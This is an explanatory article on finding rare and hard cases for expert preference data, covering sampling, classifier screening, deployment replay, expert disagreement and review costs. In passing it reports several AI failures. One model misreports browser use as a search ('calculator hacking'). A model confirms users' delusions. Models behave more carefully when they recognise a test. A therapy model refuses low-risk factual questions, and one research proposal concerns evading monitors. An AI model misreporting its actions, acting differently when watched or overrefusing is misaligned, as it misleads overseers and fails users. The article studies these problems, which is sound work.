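Smaller samples often contain no cases. The chance of finding none in N messages at prevalence p is (1 − p)^N. With 10,000 messages and a prevalence of 0.01%, the expected number of cases is one, but the chance of finding none is 37%. At that prevalence, a 95% chance of finding at least one case requires about 30,000 messages.

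*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that a random sample gives the right rate on average, but individual estimates vary widely when the cases being counted are rare. If random samples of 100,000 messages contain ten cases on average, a typical sample will be off by about three, or roughly a third.

User complaints are an unreliable way to find these cases, because someone whose delusion the model has just confirmed may be very pleased with the reply. Among the user-rated conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion had more thumbs-up ratings than average. Reading every conversation isn't feasible either. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content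 in millions of ChatGPT messages.

### Screening with a classifier

A screening classifier checks every message, and experts read only those it flags. Suppose a classifier has 90% recall, meaning that it flags 90% of real cases, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it also flags one in every thousand other messages. With these invented rates, ten million messages at a prevalence of 0.01% divide as follows:

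| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other messages | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| All messages | 10,899 | 9,989,101 | 10,000,000 |

Experts now read about 10,900 messages instead of ten million. Precision is 8.3%, so they read about twelve messages for each real case. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

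Reducing false positives would save experts more reading than improving recall would. With perfect recall, they would still read eleven messages per case. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would reduce that to about two.

The same arithmetic shows why prevalence estimates are fragile. The classifier flags 0.109% of messages, nearly eleven times the true prevalence, so the developer has to correct for false positives:

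prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

With the correct rates, the formula returns 0.01%. If the developer believes that the false-positive rate is 0.105% instead of 0.1%, the formula returns 0.0044%, less than half as much.

Long runs of false positives also tire reviewers. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's effort to find advertisements that become offensive next to a particular query, such as one for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for a dress for an eight-year-old. It reports that raters struggle to stay focused and consistent when nearly everything they see is harmless.

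Some false positives are worth keeping for training. A novelist who asks how a character with delusions might talk needs help with the character, and comparisons on such prompts can teach a model not to respond as if the novelist were ill. Stamatis and colleagues asked Ash factual questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate. Ash answered directly 5% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-5. This may be a deliberate choice for a therapy product, but it would be a serious fault in a general assistant.

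### Adding a second stage

A developer can pass the flagged messages to a stronger classifier that would be too slow or expensive to run on everything. If this second classifier keeps 95% of the real cases and rejects 95% of the false positives, experts receive 855 real cases and 500 false positives, or about 1.6 messages per real case. Overall recall falls to 85.5%, because the recalls of the two stages multiply. Rejecting 95% of the false positives is also hard, since these messages resembled real cases closely enough to pass the first stage.

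Sharma and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to remove irrelevant conversations and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 to rate the severity of the rest. The first stage kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this standard is lenient on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" as a match for "severe".

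Ash's safety system also has a fast filter designed for high recall, followed by a slower language model designed for precision. Psychologists read the sessions that the AI judge flagged but this system had not, and confirmed signs of suicide risk or self-harm in 45 of 276 sessions from September and 35 of 68 from December. Requiring three of the four checks to agree seems to have raised precision on these less obvious sessions from 16% to 51%, though it probably also excluded some real cases.

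Once experts have confirmed some cases, the developer can search for similar ones. Kumar and colleagues started with a small set of advertisements that people had labelled offensive. They linked advertisements with similar images or landing pages, spread the "offensive" label along those links, and sent several thousand of the resulting borderline examples to human raters. They also drew on advertisements that existing filters had blocked, because those shown to users would not have included the offences that the filters caught. A chatbot developer whose safeguards divert some conversations should likewise sample both the diverted conversations and the rest. Searching by similarity still favours cases that resemble the first ones found.

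### Risk that builds up over many turns

Classifying one message at a time fails when no single message is alarming. OpenAI pointed out in May 2026 that an ordinary-looking request can mean something different after signs of distress, which may be in a separate conversation. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not trigger, but the conversational model recognised the code and provided crisis resources.

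Delusions can also grow gradually. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations in which, over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, users came to believe in elaborate plots against them. The users offered technical glitches and coincidences as evidence, and Claude kept confirming their suspicions. In most of the groups of distorted-belief conversations that the team examined, the problem worsened as the conversation continued.

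To find such cases, a classifier has to assess whole conversations or a user's recent history, and developers should calculate prevalence per conversation or per user. They also have to choose which turn the experts will judge. Suppose a user's suspicion begins at message 10 and has become a fixed delusion by message 45. Comparing replies to message 45 teaches the model how to talk to someone who is already convinced. The model could learn to avoid strengthening the belief if experts compared replies to message 10 instead, but they would have to recognise a small mistake before its consequences are visible. Both comparisons seem necessary, and a classifier that flags only the most alarming message would miss the earlier turn.

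OpenAI reports that changes to training and policies, together with its notes on earlier signs of danger, improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These results come from difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, so they don't measure how much safer ordinary use became. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

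### Weighting an enriched sample

An enriched sample is one in which the developer has deliberately included more rare cases than a random sample would contain. It shows how a model behaves in rare situations but makes those situations look more common than they are. To correct this, the developer records each item's chance of selection and weights the item by the inverse of that chance, so a message with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten messages.

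Suppose experts read all 10,899 flagged messages from the example above and a random 10,000 of the 9,989,101 that the classifier did not flag. In the estimate, each flagged message counts once and each sampled unflagged message counts about 999 times. The unflagged messages include 100 real cases, but the sample has only about a 10% chance of including one. The estimated total is 900 if the sample includes none of them and 1,899 if it includes one. The average over many samples is the correct 1,000, but a single sample is unlikely to give a figure close to it.

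*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives the general formula, called importance sampling, for estimating a failure rate from N items:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of f(z) × P(z)/Q(z).

Here f(z) is 1 if item z is a failure and 0 if it isn't, P(z) is the chance of drawing the item in ordinary sampling, and Q(z) is the chance of drawing it in enriched sampling. An item that enriched sampling almost never draws has a very large weight if it appears. The paper limits the weights by mixing in ordinary random draws. If these make up a tenth of the sample, Q(z) is at least a tenth of P(z), so no weight can exceed 10.

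The method still depends on having sampled every type of failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested it on programming tasks after making the models' failures more frequent. When the enriched sample included few of the failures that occurred in ordinary sampling, the weighted estimates were usually far too low. Occasionally they were far too high, because one rare failure dominated the result. *Label-Efficient Monitoring* therefore recommends dividing items into groups and weighting them within each group, so that a misleading classifier score distorts the estimate less.

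These weights are for measuring rates. Applying them to training comparisons would reduce the rare cases to 0.01% of the total again, which would defeat the purpose of finding them.

### Cases that people or models write

Developers can create cases instead of finding them. This avoids the privacy problems of reading real conversations and can supply any number of examples, but every method of creating cases changes what they look like.

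In adversarial prompting, testers look for inputs that make a model fail, either by writing new ones or by reusing real prompts that caused earlier failures. This finds severe failures quickly but reveals little about ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined how well real prompts that had caused failures in OpenAI's models could forecast the behaviour of new ones. In 13 instances, the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 when a new model came out. The prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in seven, which is close to chance.

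Models can also often recognise artificial tests. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each of several standard test sets as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, the responses experts compare will be better than those users get.

Experts can write cases from professional experience, including some that no classifier has found, but their cases may be too clear. Stamatis and colleagues used an existing set of 30 suicide-related questions that clinicians had rated for risk. Each is a single, explicit question. Real users were often indirect, and in one session the only sign of risk was the letters "SH", for self-harm, in the last message. Clinicians can imitate such language if they have seen it, so showing them real conversations first would probably help.

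A simulated user is a language model that plays a person and can hold a long conversation at little cost. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their information at the start, and when the assistant made a mistake, they changed course without objecting. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, compared with 92.7 for people measured against one another. More capable models were not reliably more realistic as users.

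Other studies found similar differences. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users were polite in 39.2% of turns and people in 19.9%, although instructions to be less polite reduced some of the problems. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found that they missed some human behaviours and invented others. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when evaluating assistants. Both views may be right, since a simulator could help identify the better of two assistants even if it doesn't behave like an unusual user. None of these studies concerned people in crisis, but a simulated patient who calmly describes every symptom in the first message would be a poor example for teaching a model to notice hidden distress.

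In taxonomy-guided generation, a model writes prompts for every type of situation in a taxonomy. Without one, models tend to produce similar prompts and miss whole subjects. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) based its taxonomy on China's official catalogue of undergraduate subjects. For each subject, a model proposed types of question over three rounds, refined the descriptions, wrote prompts and checked that each was complete and feasible. GPT-4 wrote 27,715 prompts this way, and DeepSeek-V2 wrote 50,929. The two sets had almost the same distribution across disciplines, which suggests that the taxonomy largely determined the mix.

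This control helps with rare cases because the developer can request as many examples of a rare type as of a common one. But the data will not cover anything the taxonomy omits. Jin and colleagues cut the catalogue from 816 subjects to 724, mainly by dropping little-used languages, which are a typical rare case. They also revised prompts that a model classified as beyond a language model's abilities. Most of these required physical actions or something similar, but the same check could remove difficult questions that a future model ought to handle.

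### Behaviour that no deployed model has shown

Some failures first appear with a new model, so no search of old responses can find them. OpenAI looks for them by replaying old conversations. It keeps a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, deletes the old model's reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that this would have revealed GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking" before release. The model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. Replaying could reveal this new behaviour because the old conversations contained the kinds of request that led to it.

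Replay is well suited to collecting comparisons, because experts judge the new model's own responses to real users. It predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 instances in which Williams and colleagues tested the adversarial prompts. Its frequency estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, though some errors were much larger. For GPT-5.4, it predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual figure was 35.2.

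OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks from smaller tests. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. The highest probability they observe rises predictably as they add queries, so they can extrapolate to up to a thousand times more queries than they tested. The queries with the highest probabilities would also be good candidates for expert comparison, since repeated sampling is most likely to produce both a good and a bad response to them.

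If the current model handles a dangerous situation well every time, both responses in a pair will be good, and comparing them will teach the reward model little about the failure it should penalise. A developer can take bad responses from an older model or train a version that fails more often, but these responses may not resemble the mistakes a future model will make.

Replay also cannot find failures that depend on new abilities. For example, conversations from before a model could send email contain no requests that would lead it to send a harmful email. Developers rely on experts and adversarial testers to imagine such failures, and cannot use past conversations to estimate how often they will occur.

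## Hard behaviours and disagreement among experts

Once someone has found a rare case, its rarity no longer matters, but a hard case is still hard when it reaches the right expert. Three things make a judgement hard. Lay reviewers may get it wrong too often to be useful, an expert may need a long time to reach a verdict, and experts who have taken that time may still disagree. These often occur together, but each can occur without the other two:

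| What makes the judgement hard | Example |
|---|---|
| Only that lay reviewers are unreliable | Does a short reply encourage a distressed person to say more? |
| Only that it takes a long time | Which of two summaries of a 300-page contract lists every deadline? |
| Only that experts disagree | Which of two refried bean recipes better imitates the poem "Jabberwocky"? |

The question about encouragement comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, in which experts and crowdworkers annotated 200 conversations, typically a few hundred words long or less. The experts had a median weighted kappa of 0.69 on this question. Crowdworkers were consistently less reliable than experts. The contract is an invented example. Any careful reader could check it in a day, and careful readers would agree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025)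 gives the recipe request as an example of a prompt on which reviewers disagree because of taste, and poets would probably disagree too.

Each difficulty needs a different remedy. A developer can hire experts if lay reviewers are unreliable, and pay for more hours if the work is slow. If experts disagree, the developer has to decide how to interpret the disagreement. Experts are necessary only for the first difficulty, since any careful reader can check the contract and any panel of readers can compare the recipes.

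The difficulties are harder to separate in measurements. Without an answer key, researchers usually show that lay reviewers are unreliable by comparing them with experts, which works only if the experts agree. If two experts give the same verdict 53% of the time, a crowdworker who matches an expert 53% of the time looks as good as a second expert. People can also disagree because they are short of time and misread things.

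### How Anthropic collected TASTE

The 53% figure comes from *TASTE* (AI Safety Taste Evaluation; Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test from Anthropic's fellowship programme of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody can look up which of two research proposals is better, so the team needed expert verdicts as its answer key and had to find out which verdicts to trust.

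The team began with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for the fellowship. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it. The team added some questions of their own and filtered the set to 45 prompts. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each prompt, and several rounds of automatic selection, with some human feedback, reduced these to three per prompt. That left 135 proposals, each describing one problem and how to study it. One is about whether a model trying to evade its monitors would benefit from noticing side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

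Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, four to each prompt. The work had three stages:

1. Each researcher read the three proposals for a prompt alone and gave each an overall score from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical idea from a language model and 5 meant one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also scored the research question and the method, ranked the proposals, wrote comments and rated their own confidence on the prompt as weak, medium or strong.
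2. The four researchers split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised their own scores and confidence. Partners did not have to agree.

Unlike NVIDIA, whose scale had no option for a tie, Baig and colleagues told researchers to expect ties and to state a preference only when confident of it. Researchers could also skip prompts outside their expertise.

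Two researchers disagreed about proposals on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. One favoured a simple study of whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, as a foundation for later work. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. They still disagreed after discussing the proposals. The first researcher gave both the same score in the end, but neither researcher changed their ranking.

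### What discussion and confidence did to agreement

Partners who have just talked may agree because one persuaded the other, even if both are wrong. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. The table gives the agreement rate for proposals written for the same prompt, with the number of comparisons in brackets. Ties do not count, so random guessing would give 50% agreement.

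| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

The team's main result is that agreement rose from 53% for all verdicts before discussion to 68% for strong-confidence verdicts after it. This comparison combines the effects of discussion and filtering by confidence, and neither did much alone. Agreement across all verdicts was still about chance after discussion, and strong-confidence verdicts initially had only a slightly higher agreement rate than weak ones.

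A plausible explanation is that discussion made the confidence ratings more meaningful. Someone who is still sure after hearing a colleague's objections has better grounds for being sure. The team did not get this effect by simply averaging the original scores of confident researchers with those of their partners, which gave 57% agreement.

The rise from 59% to 68% could be luck, however, because the 68% is based on only 58 comparisons. Its margin of error is about 12 percentage points, and more if the comparisons are not independent. All seven researchers who gave strong-confidence verdicts after discussion had higher agreement on those verdicts than on their original verdicts, but six of them had only two to eight such comparisons each. The seventh supplied 30 of the 58, and that person's agreement rose by only two points.

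### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

Agreement on proposals for the same prompt was 68%, which is low for an answer key, so the team also required a score gap. It kept a pair only if a researcher who was strongly confident after discussion had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This raised agreement to 83% but left only 18 comparisons.

To get more pairs, the team also compared proposals written for different prompts, which was possible because everyone had used the same five-point scale. The two-point gap raised agreement on these pairs from 64% to 79%. The two kinds together made 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them and another in 36, so a model that happened to rate those two as the researchers did would have scored well. The team therefore limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals.

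The label on each pair is one researcher's preference, and a single researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. To estimate how often other experts would agree with a label, the team used scores from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposal with the labeller. When the two proposals came from different prompts, often nobody else had judged both, so the team drew one outside researcher's score for each and counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred.

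Here is an example with invented scores. The label prefers proposal A to proposal B. Two outside researchers gave A scores of 2 and 4, and two others gave B scores of 1 and 3. There are four ways to draw one score for each:

| Score drawn for A | Score drawn for B | Agrees with the label? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | Yes |

Agreement on this pair is 75%. Across the real pairs it was 77%, based on 85 of the 92 because the other seven produced only ties. Baig and colleagues think 77% is slightly too low, since two people may use the five-point scale differently. The more usual measure, which requires the same outside researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83%, but the team could calculate it for only 50 pairs.

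Other checks were less favourable. The 77% depends partly on which pairs the cap removed, and other random selections gave between 70% and 82%. Without the four proposals that had exceeded the cap, agreement on the remaining 52 pairs was about 70%. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the outside scores contradicted the label. An AI model that disagrees with TASTE may therefore be right, which matters when interpreting the best model's 60% score.

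### How far clinicians agree

The 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians and TASTE's 77% measure different things. The clinicians judged single responses as desirable or undesirable, whereas TASTE's figure covers comparisons that the team selected because one proposal seemed clearly better. Chance agreement on single responses depends on the share that clinicians approve. If they approved half, 71% to 77% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If they approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI does not report the share they approved.

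Doctors reviewing medical answers agree about as often. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, includes 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in leniency between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

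Agreement is lower on finer scales. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) proposes a safety test for mental health chatbots and reports preliminary results from an early version. Fifteen clinicians rated simulated conversations, and their ratings matched 48% of the time on whether the chatbot had detected suicide risk and 36% on whether it had responded appropriately.

The most detailed study is *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session practising with the scales together. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. They disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where a mistake could do the most harm, and least about responses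 to people with ADHD.

Interviews showed that the three psychiatrists had different standards. The first looked mainly for anything that could hurt someone and was lenient about the rest. The second cared most about whether a reply would lead the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. The third wanted replies to take account of culture. On respecting boundaries, the third gave high marks only if the model said it was an AI and not a professional, and scored 92% of responses at 2 out of 5. The first thought it was enough for the model to recommend professional help without claiming to offer therapy.

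Comparisons might reduce some of this disagreement. The statistic that Jafari and colleagues used counts a consistent difference in strictness as disagreement, but a strict reviewer and a lenient one can still prefer the same response. Comparisons would not settle whether a model must say that it is an AI. That is a policy question, which the developer can answer in the taxonomy before reviewing starts.

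### Why reviewers disagree

To find out why the TASTE researchers disagreed, Baig and colleagues recorded their discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by main cause.

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
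| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the prompt | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, gaps in knowledge, and unclear texts or instructions account for 37% of the disagreements, and more care or information could resolve them. Another 44% come from differences in expectations or priorities that could remain between two competent people even after a long conversation.

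The physicians' disagreements also had a partly fixable cause. In a separate exercise, doctors had labelled some of the HealthBench prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the prompt lacked information or was ambiguously worded. When the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4% of cases, almost the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. Doctors apparently disagree more about what to do when a patient has left something out than about how to discuss an open medical question.

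Real users leave details out of their prompts, and a good model should notice and ask. Disagreement in HealthBench was highest, at 30.0%, on whether the model had sought enough context. Adding the missing details to every prompt would raise agreement, but only by removing the situation the model needs to learn about. The gain would also be limited, because missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of the rest.

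Disagreement is also common on everyday requests. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined two general preference datasets from 2024, MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. They called a pair of responses divergent if reviewers chose different winners and at least one reviewer had more than a slight preference. Reviewers diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, and strongly preferred opposite responses on 11% and 15%, respectively.

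The researchers then examined samples of these pairs. Length was the most common cause of disagreement, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and a pair could have several causes. Formatting and unclear requests were also common. In about a fifth of the MultiPref cases, both responses refused the request and reviewers disagreed about which refusal was better. Factual errors and similar faults, which reviewers may overlook or weigh differently, contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. So most of these reviewers had understood the responses but wanted different things from them. Researchers judging proposals disagree less about style, but carelessness explains only a minority of their disagreements too.

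### The argument for discarding disputed pairs

Many developers remove pairs on which reviewers cannot agree, as NVIDIA did with its most contested ones. The makers of *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset for reward models that handle several media, dropped 15% of their samples because the doctoral students judging them reached no consensus. The reasoning behind this practice has five premises:

1. In every pair, one response is better.
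2. Each reviewer tries to identify it and sometimes makes a mistake.
3. Reviewers make their mistakes independently, so when they split evenly, the recorded winner is little better than a guess.
4. Training on wrong verdicts harms the model.
5. The developer has enough other pairs to do without the disputed ones.

If all five hold, discarding is sensible. Good evidence supports the fourth. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which raising the share of wrong labels by ten percentage points lowered a model's win rate against other models by tens of points.

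Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *RA-DPO*, where they trained models on preference pairs to recognise sexist posts. Each pair contained the right and wrong labels for a post, according to six annotators. Before this training, GPT-4o scored 0.724 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training it only on the 665 posts that had split the annotators three to three lowered the score to 0.653, while training it on all 5,536 posts, including those 665, raised it to 0.821. Half the posts, chosen mainly for high agreement, gave 0.819, and a random half gave 0.814, which is not a meaningful difference. The disputed labels did no visible damage when they made up 12% of the data. These were lay labels rather than expert comparisons, but the result suggests that developers may gain little from discarding a modest number of disputed pairs.

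### What discarding removes

For hard behaviours, the first premise is doubtful. The psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries systematically, not through random errors about a fact. When one psychiatrist gave a response 4 for boundaries, the strictest gave it 2 in 96% of cases. The third premise can also fail, because several reviewers may miss a subtle mistake that one specialist notices.

The fifth premise fails most clearly, because the disputed pairs may be the ones for which the developer hired experts. As an invented example, suppose a developer has 900 easy pairs, of which reviewers dispute 5%, and 100 hard pairs, of which they dispute 40%. Discarding every disputed pair leaves 855 easy ones and 60 hard ones, so the hard share falls from 10% to 6.6%. The remaining 60 are also probably the easiest of the hard pairs. Reported agreement rises from 91.5% to 100%, so the data appear to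 have improved, but the model will learn less about the cases that most need expert judgement.

TASTE involves the same trade-off. About 72% of its researchers' scores were 2 or 3, so most proposals were close in quality, and the two-point rule excludes close pairs. Someone choosing the next research project must often decide between nearly equal proposals. Excluding them is reasonable for a test, which needs an answer key. It would be less suitable for training data, because a model could learn to separate strong proposals from weak ones and still be unable to choose between two good ones.

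However, disputed pairs are not always difficult ones. *PADMÉ* (2026) describes a set of comparisons for testing AI judges. Three people judged each pair and recorded whether they were guessing, leaning or certain. They agreed more on the 41 pairs where all three were certain than on the other 109. But when AI judges filtered the set, they removed pairs that had split the annotators, not pairs the annotators felt less sure about. Average confidence on the remaining pairs was 1.51 out of 2, so many still required a real decision. The HealthBench results also suggest that filtering out disputed cases would remove unclear prompts more than medically uncertain ones. A developer can check which kind of case is being removed by comparing the topics and the reviewers' confidence before and after filtering.

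### Alternatives to discarding

A developer can instead train the reward model to predict how far reviewers will differ. Zhang and colleagues did this by having the model give each response an average score and a spread, instead of a single number. Together these predict how many reviewers will choose each verdict. A score difference of less than 0.5 either way counts as a tie. In this example, with invented numbers, response A leads by one point on average in both rows:

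| Spread of the score difference (standard deviation) | Prefer A | Tie | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| 3 | 57% | 13% | 31% |

An ordinary reward model would give A the same one-point lead in both cases. The version with a spread shows that in the second case nearly a third of reviewers prefer B. The developer could then decide how the model should handle such requests, for instance by asking the user what they meant.

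On MultiPref, this method picked the preferred response about 66% of the time, as often as an ordinary reward model. It was better at spotting disputes. Given one strongly disputed pair and one other pair, it rated the disputed one as more divisive 62% of the time, while the ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing. That is a modest success rate, and the model was a small one from 2024. The method also needs several verdicts per pair for training, which is expensive when the reviewers are specialists.

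Another option is adjudication, in which a senior expert or the reviewers together re-examine a split verdict and decide. This suits disagreements that arise from misreading or missing knowledge. In one of the sexism datasets that Wang and colleagues used, three annotators labelled each of 20,000 posts and experts settled the final label. The annotators were split on 22% of posts, but the final label differed from the majority on only 4.7%. Adjudicators therefore overturned the majority in at most about a fifth of the disputed cases, which is few corrections for the expert work of checking them all. When the disagreement is about values, an adjudicator can only choose a side, and that choice is better made once in the taxonomy than separately for every pair.

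A statistical alternative is to estimate how reliable each reviewer is and give less weight to doubtful verdicts. Cao and colleagues do this during training, in a loop. The model being trained estimates the probability p that the response a reviewer chose really is better. If r is the reviewer's estimated reliability, the probability that the verdict is correct is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)).

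The reviewer's new reliability is the average of this result over all their verdicts, and the cycle repeats. If the model gives the chosen response only a 30% chance of being better, a verdict from a reviewer with a reliability of 0.95 is 89% likely to be correct, and training mostly follows it. If the reviewer's reliability is 0.6, the verdict is 39% likely to be correct, and training pushes the model towards the response the reviewer rejected. This approach raised the win rates of two small models by up to seven percentage points on a general test.

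Weighting reviewers by their estimated reliability is riskier with experts because it still assumes that one response is truly better. A specialist who often sees what others miss will disagree with both the model and the other reviewers, and so will be rated unreliable. Their verdicts will then count for little or even be reversed. The gain may also be small. If physicians' verdicts elsewhere vary as little from person to person as they did in HealthBench, few physicians are unreliable enough to justify giving them less weight.

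A fairer way to find unreliable verdicts is to check whether reviewers agree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends excluding or giving less weight to annotators whose answers are inconsistent, and to items whose verdicts change with the wording of the question. A psychiatrist who gives two different verdicts on the same pair is probably unsure, while one who repeats a verdict that differs from a colleague's probably has a different standard. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement there comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. A developer could show each expert a few pairs again some weeks later to learn how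 much agreement it can reasonably expect between two experts.

All of these methods require the developer to keep every reviewer's verdict, not just the merged result. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the most disputed pairs and merged the verdicts on the rest, so the study of why its reviewers disagreed was possible only because NVIDIA still had the original verdicts.

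## How many comparisons a small pool of experts can produce

Collecting several verdicts on each pair, or asking experts to judge some pairs twice, uses up hours that experts have few of. A developer can estimate in advance how many comparisons a pool will supply:

usable comparisons = experts × hours per expert × verdicts per hour × share kept / verdicts per comparison.

A pool of 170 experts, about as many as OpenAI had on its mental health project, could produce about 2,270 comparisons a month if each expert works 5 hours a month and gives 10 verdicts an hour, 80% of verdicts survive quality checks and filtering, and each comparison needs three of the surviving verdicts (170 × 5 × 10 × 0.8 / 3). All of these figures except the number of experts are invented for illustration. At 2,270 comparisons a month, matching the 40,476 in NVIDIA's dataset would take about 18 months.

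Dividing the total among types of case leaves few comparisons for each. A taxonomy with six topics, four levels of severity, three contexts and five languages has 360 combinations, so each would get about six comparisons a month. Some would get fewer, because not every expert can judge every case. If only ten of the 170 can work in Portuguese, they supply about 133 comparisons a month for the 72 combinations in that language, or fewer than two each. Not every combination needs its own data, because a reward model can apply some of what it learns from one combination to similar ones. But developers can't assume this will work for the rarest combinations.

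Doubling the hours would double the output only if nothing else changed. Suppose the experts agree to work 10 hours a month but get tired, so they give 8 verdicts an hour and the developer keeps 60% of them. The pool then supplies 2,720 comparisons, which is 20% more than before, for twice the wages.

The same quantities give the cost in wages:

cost per usable comparison = hourly pay × verdicts per comparison / (verdicts per hour × share kept).

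At $200 an hour and the original figures, each comparison costs $75.

### The hours behind TASTE

Ten verdicts an hour is about the pace at which researchers first read the proposals for TASTE, the test of research judgement. The protocol that Baig and colleagues used allowed each researcher 90 minutes for five prompts, or 18 minutes per prompt. Ranking the three proposals for a prompt gives three verdicts, including ties. The discussions took another 60 minutes per five prompts. The 45 prompts made nine groups of five, with four researchers to each prompt, so the protocol required

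9 × 4 × (1.5 + 1) = 90 expert hours.

The result was 92 pairs, each of which took about one hour of expert time. The data contain 1,071 of the 1,080 scores that four people could have given before and after discussion, so researchers skipped very few.

An hour per pair is a low estimate for ordinary preference comparisons. Only 18 of the 92 pairs compared two responses to the same prompt, and the team derived the other 74 from existing scores without extra reading. If only those 18 had been usable, each would have taken five expert hours.

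Baig and colleagues do not publish what they paid. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job listings, gives a median advertised rate of $90 an hour in early December 2026 for red-teaming and AI safety roles open to US residents. At that rate, the 90 hours would cost $8,100, or $88 per pair, before recruitment and administration.

The team also collected judgements it could not use. Four of the researchers judged proposals for 24 more prompts, but the team left these out because the researchers agreed much less. In another exercise, researchers compared longer proposals of about 500 words without a discussion stage and agreed only about half the time. The team concluded that the researchers had needed more time and a discussion. Hurrying experts through hard comparisons can therefore produce more verdicts per hour but leave almost none worth keeping.

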